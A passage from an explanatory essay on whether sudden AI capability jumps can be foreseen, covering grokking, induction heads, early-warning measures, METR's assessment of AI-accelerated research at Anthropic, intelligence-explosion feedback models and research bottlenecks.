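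In their most dramatic case, they trained a network on half of a division table and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of being able to do the test examples until about step 100,000, and it mastered them close to step 1,000,000. They called this late and sudden success grokking. Nobody could have predicted it from accuracy on the training examples, which had been almost perfect for more than 99% of the run.

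The delay depends on the amount of data. On another table, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to success by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. Power and colleagues found this useful regularity by measuring, and it doesn't show what the network is doing during the delay.

### Addition by rotation

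Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then took the finished network apart. It had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle. To add two numbers, it combines their two rotations, using identities from school trigonometry:

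cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between one number and the next. It equals 360° × k/113, where the whole number k is called the frequency. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

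The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

A clock with five hours makes this easier to follow. Take k = 1, so that w is 72°, and add 3 and 4. The number 3 sits at 216° and 4 sits at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. Those are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

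| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

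Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output, and the results are about as strong as evidence for a circuit gets. The network did no better than chance when they deleted the five frequencies, and when they deleted everything else it did slightly better than it had with its full output.

### Eight thousand epochs of hidden progress

Knowing the circuit made it possible to measure how much of it existed at each point in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when it can use everything except those frequencies. Removing the five frequencies hardly raises the training loss while the network still relies on memory, but raises it a lot once the network relies on rotation.

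They found three phases, which they dated in epochs (passes through the training examples):

| Epochs | What happened inside | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training examples | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation circuit formed, and both measures moved steadily | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappeared | Fell suddenly |

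The circuit took 8,000 epochs to form, with no visible effect on the test score. The score jumped at the end, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Weight decay is a standard setting that keeps pushing all of a network's parameters towards zero. Without it or something like it, these networks never grokked.

This case has a known circuit and a measurement, restricted loss, that changes before the jump, but the measurement would not have helped anyone training such a network for the first time. To calculate it, you need to know which five frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues identified those from the finished network. They then applied the measure to copies saved during training. They acknowledge that they also lack a rule for predicting when the jump will come.

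### Predicting that a network will forget

A later explanation of grokking did lead to predictions that experiments then confirmed. In their survey of research on the inner workings of networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever circuit performs the task with smaller parameters.

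Memorising needs more resources with every example, while a general method needs the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising needs 1 unit per example and the general method needs 1,000 units in total. With 3,000 examples, the general method needs fewer units, so the network should eventually switch to it. With 500 examples, the network should keep memorising.

This leads to the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising, and lose an ability it had, if it is trained further on only 500 examples. A network trained on about 1,000 examples, the break-even point, should generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both effects, which the researchers named ungrokking and semi-grokking.

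This is the best example of a mechanistic prediction in this literature, because the explanation came before the observation and could easily have been wrong. It predicts whether a network will have an ability, given the amount of data, but not the training step at which the ability will appear.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker. Networks that grok are trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text once or a few times. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

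### Continuing a repeated sequence

Induction heads are found in real language models, and researchers understand them nearly as well. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

It takes two heads in different layers to do this. Suppose the text so far is "red 7 blue 4 red". A head in an earlier layer labels each token with the token before it:

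| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | 7 | blue | 4 | red |
| Label | (none) | after red | after 7 | after blue | after 4 |

The model now has to predict what follows the second "red". The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token with the label "after red". It finds the token 7 at position 2 and raises the probability that 7 comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it, because the induction head needs the labels that the first head writes.

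*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) measured how much models learn from the earlier text in a passage by comparing their loss at the 500th token with their loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Models of very different sizes reached about the same value.

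Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. The change affected so many tokens that it made a small bump in the overall loss, whereas most new abilities are far too small to show up there. Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book and found two effects that an induction head would produce. After the change, the models were better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

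Induction heads could form at the same time as the jump in in-context learning without causing it, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested a prediction. If models learn from context using induction heads, an architecture that makes these heads easier to build should make the jump happen earlier. The experiment changed the transformer to let each token carry some information about the token before it, so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the jump, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier.

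The evidence is strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each large model. Other researchers have since found that heads other than induction heads are mainly responsible when a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, the ability that surprised people in GPT-3. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads turn into these other heads later in training.

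### An equation for when they form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the missing rule. They trained models with many combinations of batch size and context size, and found when induction heads began to form in each. The result fits a short equation:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of parameter updates before the heads begin to form. B is the batch size, the number of passages the model reads for each update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 passages, it gives about 780, though the model will have read almost nine times as much text by then.

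The correlation between the predicted and observed number of training tokens was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters made no significant difference. This is unusual because people mostly describe abilities as appearing at a certain model size. Every model with at least two layers gains this ability very early in training, so comparing only fully trained models would not have revealed when it appears.

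Aoyama and colleagues also found what kind of data the heads need to form. They generated artificial text and varied how often a token reappears in a passage and how reliably the same token follows it again. By their fitted formula, if one token in ten is a reappearance, the token that followed it before has to follow it again about 37% of the time. If one token in a hundred is a reappearance, that rises to about 89%. Below these rates, the heads mostly fail to form. This makes sense because an induction head copies the token that came next before, which is only useful if that token tends to come next again.

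This prediction is only partly mechanistic. Aoyama and colleagues chose what to measure based on knowledge of the circuit, but they fitted the exponents 0.37 and 0.62 to their results, and nobody has derived them from how transformers learn. Extrapolating about a mechanism is much better than extrapolating about a test score, but it can still fail when conditions change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical study, longer contexts slow the heads' formation, while in the equation they speed it up. Discussing a similar conflict with another paper, Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context provides more text per update and more repetition, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the training task.

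### Thirty runs with the same settings

The equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, although chance makes some runs faster than others. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict individual runs by watching for the first half of the circuit, the head that labels each token with the one before it.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language. They learned to continue repeated sequences at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The labelling head always formed first, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they gained the ability. Training loss predicted this order just as well, but only about 50 steps before the ability appeared.

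Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. The rule gave a range of steps in which the ability should appear. The ability appeared within that range in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

Howe's most useful experiments tried to make the rule fail. The rule should not predict an ability that never arrives, so Howe also trained networks that could not learn to continue repeated sequences, for instance because their training text contained no repetition. The rule raised no alarm for these networks. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful for other reasons. The labelling head now formed in networks that could never gain the ability, and the rule raised a false alarm for all ten of them. Howe fixed this by also requiring a small improvement in the model's copying. With both conditions,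 there were no false alarms.

The rule also failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, because the alarm no longer came about 975 steps before the ability. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the ability. So if the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the ability should arrive at around step 5,950. This version of the rule passed a test on five new runs at another learning rate, though nobody knows why the fraction is 84%.

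Howe's forecasts meet all three requirements better than anything else here, although the timing rule applies only once the first half of the circuit exists. Howe worked alone with one graphics card, and the forecasts cover only one ability in very small models. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor.

Howe's measurements of the Pythia models also allow a rough check on the equation from Aoyama and colleagues. Pythia was trained on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per update, and for those settings the equation predicts that induction heads form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Howe found no sign of them at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones in the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion, so they formed at least 30% later than predicted. That is reasonably close for an equation that covers such a wide range of settings, but a correlation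 of 0.986 still allows sizeable errors in a single forecast.

### Looking for early signs in larger models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated count. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The training step at which a model learned the task varied widely with the seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

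For each ability, researchers took the first saved copy of a model that had it and the copy before that, which typically came 1,000 steps earlier. They transferred only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one. A head's attention pattern determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. The transfer produced most of the ability in the earlier copy, so the rest of the network could apparently already support the ability once these attention patterns were in place.

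This is good evidence about what causes the jump, but it isn't a forecast. Baherwani and colleagues could choose which patterns to transfer only because they had the later copy. They also defined each ability mainly by a single prompt, so their results are about narrow skills.

Some researchers look for a sign of a coming jump that doesn't require knowing the circuit, because such a sign might work for any ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) used RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a network's internal activity spreads over. RankMe is 4 if the activity spreads evenly over four directions and 1 if it all lies along one line.

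Billa trained networks of six sizes on eight simple tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Early in training, RankMe collapsed on every task and then recovered. The collapse always came before the ability on the difficult tasks, and at about the same time on the easy ones. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the collapse and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model could do a set of logic puzzles. Billa concludes that we can use RankMe to predict whether an ability is coming, but not when.

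Even the claim that RankMe predicts whether an ability will appear looks too strong. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe for the puzzles reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000 of 143,000. It did the same at the same steps in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that never gained the ability, reaching 28% on the puzzles before falling back to 4%. A signal that appears at the start of training whether or not the ability follows is of little use as a warning. Howe's networks that were unable to learn the skill are the right kind of test for a measure like this.

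The other general measure, the local learning coefficient, describes the geometry of the loss. It measures roughly how much the network's parameters can vary around their current values before the loss starts to rise. The coefficient has changed at the same time as known events in training, such as the formation of induction heads. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers matched these changes to the events only afterwards, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict one. In Billa's smallest networks, it gave no distinct advance signal.

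According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warnings was found in hindsight. For example, circuits for recalling facts form while a model's factual knowledge is stuck on a plateau, and attention patterns that follow grammar form before scores on a grammar test improve. These delays are real, and a developer might be able to use them. But in almost every case, the researchers found the early sign with a measure they had designed after studying the finished mechanism, which is much easier than finding one without knowing what it will lead to.

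*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more optimistically that if researchers can identify the pretraining loss at which each class of abilities tends to appear, developers will know when to start looking for them. Like OpenAI's loss scale, this would help only with abilities that some earlier model already has.

### How much of a model can anyone explain?

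For the network that adds modulo 113, a formula with only the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. There seems to be no comparable figure for a large language model. The closest may be Olsson and colleagues' estimate that over 75% of models' eventual gain from context appears while induction heads are forming. They warn against crediting all of that gain to induction heads, because other mechanisms may form at the same time.

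The share of a language model's behavior that has been explained is also hard to define, because the model accepts any text. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and researchers can check every one. Even if they could explain 99% of a language model's outputs, the abilities that matter most might be in the other 1%, just as an average loss can obscure them.

Nate Soares's complaint that nobody has been able to name a new system's specific capabilities in advance is therefore still fair when applied to predictions from mechanisms. Ungrokking is a partial exception, in a tiny network. Howe named an ability and predicted when it would arrive, but only because Olsson and colleagues had found it in other models four years earlier. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's scores on a specific coding test, but did so by extending a trend. Nobody has yet used a circuit to predict that a frontier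 model would have an ability no earlier model had.

Researchers discover circuits by analyzing a network that already has the ability. When an ability is new, they have no such network to study, unless a smaller one contains a simple version. The quantization model would avoid this problem, but only if someone could list the skills that a network learns.

Researchers also have to recognise what they find. The addition network's algorithm rests on Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves and has been known to mathematicians for two centuries. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on the funding of American mathematics, Park (2026) argues that Nanda and colleagues could not have decoded the network without knowing Fourier analysis, and that no equivalent framework exists yet for the internals of frontier models.

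Park is probably right about that case, but people can sometimes recognise a structure they haven't seen before. Induction heads had no name until people found them, and the idea turned out to be simple enough to explain in a sentence. According to a colleague, Soares sees the possibility of unfamiliar algorithms as a reason to look. If nobody had known this way of adding, we could have learned it from the network. But people most want to foresee abilities that go beyond what anyone can do now, such as proving theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, and the circuits behind those abilities are the least likely to resemble something in a textbook.

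## Does faster iteration make jumps harder to foresee?

Researchers can analyze a new model only once it exists, and its developer may have replaced it by the time they finish. The number of generations they lag behind is the analysis time divided by the time between models. If a full analysis takes 12 months, they are one generation behind when a new model arrives every 12 months and six generations behind when one arrives every two months.

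At Anthropic the gap may already be that short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. But they may not all be new generations. The LessWrong user dprkay noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that one of the three, and an early version of another, share dates with public models, and inferred that they are different saved copies of the same pretrained models.

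Counting generations exaggerates the problem if the generations are getting smaller. If a company replaces one big yearly release with six small ones, a 12-month analysis will finish six generations behind instead of one, but 12 months of progress behind either way. The small releases may even help forecasters, because each model is closer to the one before. The amount of progress made during the analysis matters more than the number of releases. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same analysis will finish behind by what used to be two years of progress.

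The argument also leaves out that researchers can reuse some findings from earlier models and get faster at analyzing new ones. Howe's forecasts in 2026, for example, still relied on the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022. AI can also speed up analysis, and if it halves the analysis time while doubling the pace of progress, the lag stays the same.

So far, measurement has had trouble keeping up with new models, even though measuring what a model can do should be easier than explaining how it does it. The Decoder describes a METR paper on when AI agents become more expensive than people. The paper covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, among others, but not Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which had come out since.

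METR had a different problem with an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. For newly recruited developers, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But METR (2026) warned that the experiment was losing some developers and tasks as AI use spread, and that the true speed-up could be much higher among those, so it began redesigning the study. A forecaster who took the original result at face value could have concluded that AI was barely helping programmers.

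### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress has sped up comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff reviewed records including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and held about 15 interviews.

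METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

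That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

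METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but steady growth can't explain why the scores began to rise faster. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Their position is close to that of the researcher who runs 600 experiments a year and so can test guesses.

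The 80% is the weakest of the headline figures, because outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make the work harder to check, but says publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

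Most of the evidence METR could publish about how much AI contributed to the acceleration is timing and staff testimony. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff who use the most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. However, METR (2026) also reported a case where people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. The staff don't all agree about the cause, either. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mention hiring, one as the biggest factor, and that a third favors a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

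Code output gives a rougher check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. More than doubling is consistent with a factor of 12, but also with a factor of 3.

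### A steeper line or a single jump

A faster trend and a single capability jump can produce the same gain over a year. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to METR's result. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The two views lead to different forecasts for next year. dprkay reads the chart as showing that the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If Ord is right, roughly 21 of the last 29 points came from the trend and 8 from the jump. A forecaster who accepts METR's line expects another 29 points next year, while one who accepts Ord's expects 21, plus an unknown amount if there is another jump.

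dprkay refitted the chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that this matched the data quite well. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

Epoch AI had similar trouble interpreting progress when reasoning models arrived. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a one-off jump combined with a trend two to three times as steep as before. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate.

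Other critics and supporters of METR's result put less weight on the chart. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, but not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on the result with public data and says he ended up convinced. A real acceleration therefore seems likely, but the public evidence is too limited to tell whether it was by a factor of 1.4 or 2.

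### How far off the expectations were

Well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

The AI Futures Project had the clearest forecast to check, because it had written down probabilities less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in their most aggressive forecast, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

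Not everybody was surprised. Zvi says he updated his views only slightly and was puzzled that others updated theirs a lot, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But that estimate also came after most of the acceleration had happened, and noticing the acceleration promptly is easier than forecasting it in 2025.

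The low forecasts had a sensible basis. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup was smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran the same reasoning backwards. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Suppose that better methods account for 60% of normal progress and growth in training compute for 40%. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve s times as fast to double the total, where

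0.4 + 0.6 × s = 2

This gives s ≈ 2.7, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute hasn't sped up, the gain in research is the square root of the gain in labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to reach that range. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

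This is the figure for someone who thinks, reads and does everything else ten times as fast, which is a much bigger gain than having ten colleagues. It is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the staff figure is unreliable and Cotra's would fall a good deal if the true acceleration were 1.4. If labour really has become ten times as productive, the forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve at research, but their explanation of why labour matters less than it seems could still be correct.

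### When software improves itself

If AI does more of the research, better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025) call this number r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought.

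Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling its efficiency doubles the speed of research. The first doubling of total research takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, efficiency has grown 2^1.2-fold, or 2.3-fold. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but AI now works 2.3 times as fast, so it takes 2/2.3 of the time, or about 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, efficiency has grown only 1.74-fold, and the next doubling takes 13.8 months.

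| r | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Time for efficiency to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 31 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | 16 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5 years |

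The first year looks almost the same in every row. Someone who thinks r is 1.0 and is off by 0.1 will misdate the 1,000-fold point by three or six years, depending on the direction of the error. When r is below 1, progress slows but never stops. When it is above 1, each round is shorter than the last, and at 1.2 the formula makes efficiency infinite in less than eight years, so something the formula leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

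Nobody can measure r to within 0.1. The obvious method is to compare how fast efficiency grew in the past with how fast research effort grew, but both rates are uncertain. If research effort grew 3-fold a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s range for algorithmic efficiency, 2- to 6-fold a year, gives an r between 0.63 and 1.63, which includes both a fading loop and a rapidly accelerating one.

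Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies expanded their staff and their experiment compute together. Suppose that doubling both historically produced 1.4 doublings of efficiency (r = 1.4), and that both matter equally. AI researchers multiply the labour but not the chips. Doubling labour alone then counts as only half a doubling of research and yields 0.7 doublings of efficiency, so each round of the feedback loop produces a smaller gain than the last. However, better software also lets many experiments run on less compute, which is partly like having more chips. How much this helps depends on whether the important experiments are small, and work by Gundlach and colleagues on scale-dependent improvements suggests that some aren't.

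r may also change. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so a value from the past decade may be too high for the next. A factor of two in Anthropic's speed doesn't settle the matter, since a fading loop can produce a temporary acceleration as well. It would help to know whether the acceleration is itself increasing. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but it was unsure how much weight to give them.

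### Choosing better experiments

AI could get around a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best attempt on each task by the 24 human experts they recruited.

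That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have caught up with the best human attempts only about three and a half months before October. Comparing models with the best person on each task sets a high standard, but eight tasks can't represent everything a frontier laboratory does. Somebody still has to decide which problem to work on, and a company's most expensive experiments may require different judgement.

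If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, using experiments 2.3 times as well makes research about 1.5 times as productive, because the square root of 2.3 is about 1.5. This is a large gain from a source that forecasters had often treated as fixed, and it makes a shortage of experiment compute less of an obstacle than it was a year ago. The gain is evidence about the speed of research, but TasteVal doesn't show whether anyone can foresee what the resulting models will do.

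### What could hold it back

Ramez Naam, who compared forecasts with AI companies' internal figures, and Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubt that the loop will lead to runaway progress. Experiments, compute and data remain bottlenecks, so making one part of research much faster soon leaves researchers waiting for the other parts.

A project might need six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Even if AI made that part instantaneous, the project would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times. The tenfold improvement therefore provides nearly all the possible gain, and someone who extrapolated from the rapid improvement in coding would greatly overestimate how much faster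 projects will get.

Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew slowly adds some support, because people have to stay closely involved if models still fail at many ordinary jobs inside a research company. METR's result applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says it doesn't know whether broader work has sped up as much.

Money could become a bottleneck too. From OpenAI's published figures, dprkay estimates that the heaviest-spending tenth of its researchers were each using at least $7,500 of AI output a day at list price by mid-August, double July's amount. Even if OpenAI's actual cost is only a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day for each of those researchers. Companies can reduce the cost per token, but dprkay thinks that might delay the problem by only a few months. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning also seems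 so high that it may be impossible to double again.

METR looked for limits of this kind and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its picture changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so Naam and Lambert can't examine it. Their argument is more convincing as a warning against extending the acceleration for several years than as a reason to expect the current pace to end in 2027, since Anthropic reached that pace with the bottlenecks in place.

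They also point out that faster progress can follow a smooth curve, even if the bottlenecks turn out to be weak. A line fits Anthropic's scores about as well after October 2025 as before. A forecaster who noticed the new slope early in 2026 could have extended it.

### Fast and still predictable

If progress speeds up by a known amount, the date of a jump becomes easier to predict. Suppose an ability is expected to appear when a model gains 30 points on some index, give or take 6, and the index rises 15 points a year. The ability should arrive in two years, give or take about five months. If the index rises 30 points a year, it should arrive in one year, give or take about two and a half months, though people then have half as long to prepare.

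The difficulty comes from not knowing how fast progress is. METR would not be surprised if it were between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before, and across that range the same 30 points would take between eight and 18 months. Feedback widens the range further. Lifland and colleagues applied different methods to largely the same evidence and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

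METR's 1.9 is evidence of speed, and the forecasters' surprise at it is evidence that the speed was hard to foresee. Neither is direct evidence about which abilities will appear, nor is the recent fall in OpenAI's loss. A detail Rodriguez takes from METR's report is more useful for that question. Progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The jump that most surprised people in 2026 therefore happened in a subject where the measured pace had hardly changed. Surprises can come without faster progress on the index, and someone watching only for an acceleration would have missed this one.

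Fast iteration does make surprises harder to manage. Rodriguez argues that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next. Anthropic, for example, had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI enabled two years of progress in one. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might imminently reach the two-year line, and according to Rodriguez, it said in a later filing that it had. Even with the data, the models and the people who built them, Anthropic took several months to decide whether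 it had reached a line it had been watching for.

Outsiders are further behind because they see only the public models. Zvi concedes that, from those models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. That is much harder to argue once the unreleased models are included, which also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Forecasts based on public releases therefore extend an outdated trend, and secrecy adds to this lag however quickly researchers learn to analyse the models they can get.

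## Can a theory of deep learning close the gap?

Researchers who study the insides of models after training will always discover new capabilities somewhat late. A theory that predicted the results of training from the set-up could let them anticipate those capabilities, and in April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that one is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the study of how forces move objects in physics. Here the moving object is a network's full set of parameters, and the data, architecture and training rule determine where it goes.

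The theory they want would start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions about how training proceeds, what goes on inside the network and how well the finished model performs. It would mostly predict averages, just as the gas laws give the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
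- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Some measurements follow simple formulas, as loss does in scaling laws.
- Some training settings can be traded against each other. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps, for example, often changes little.
- Differently built networks often turn out alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

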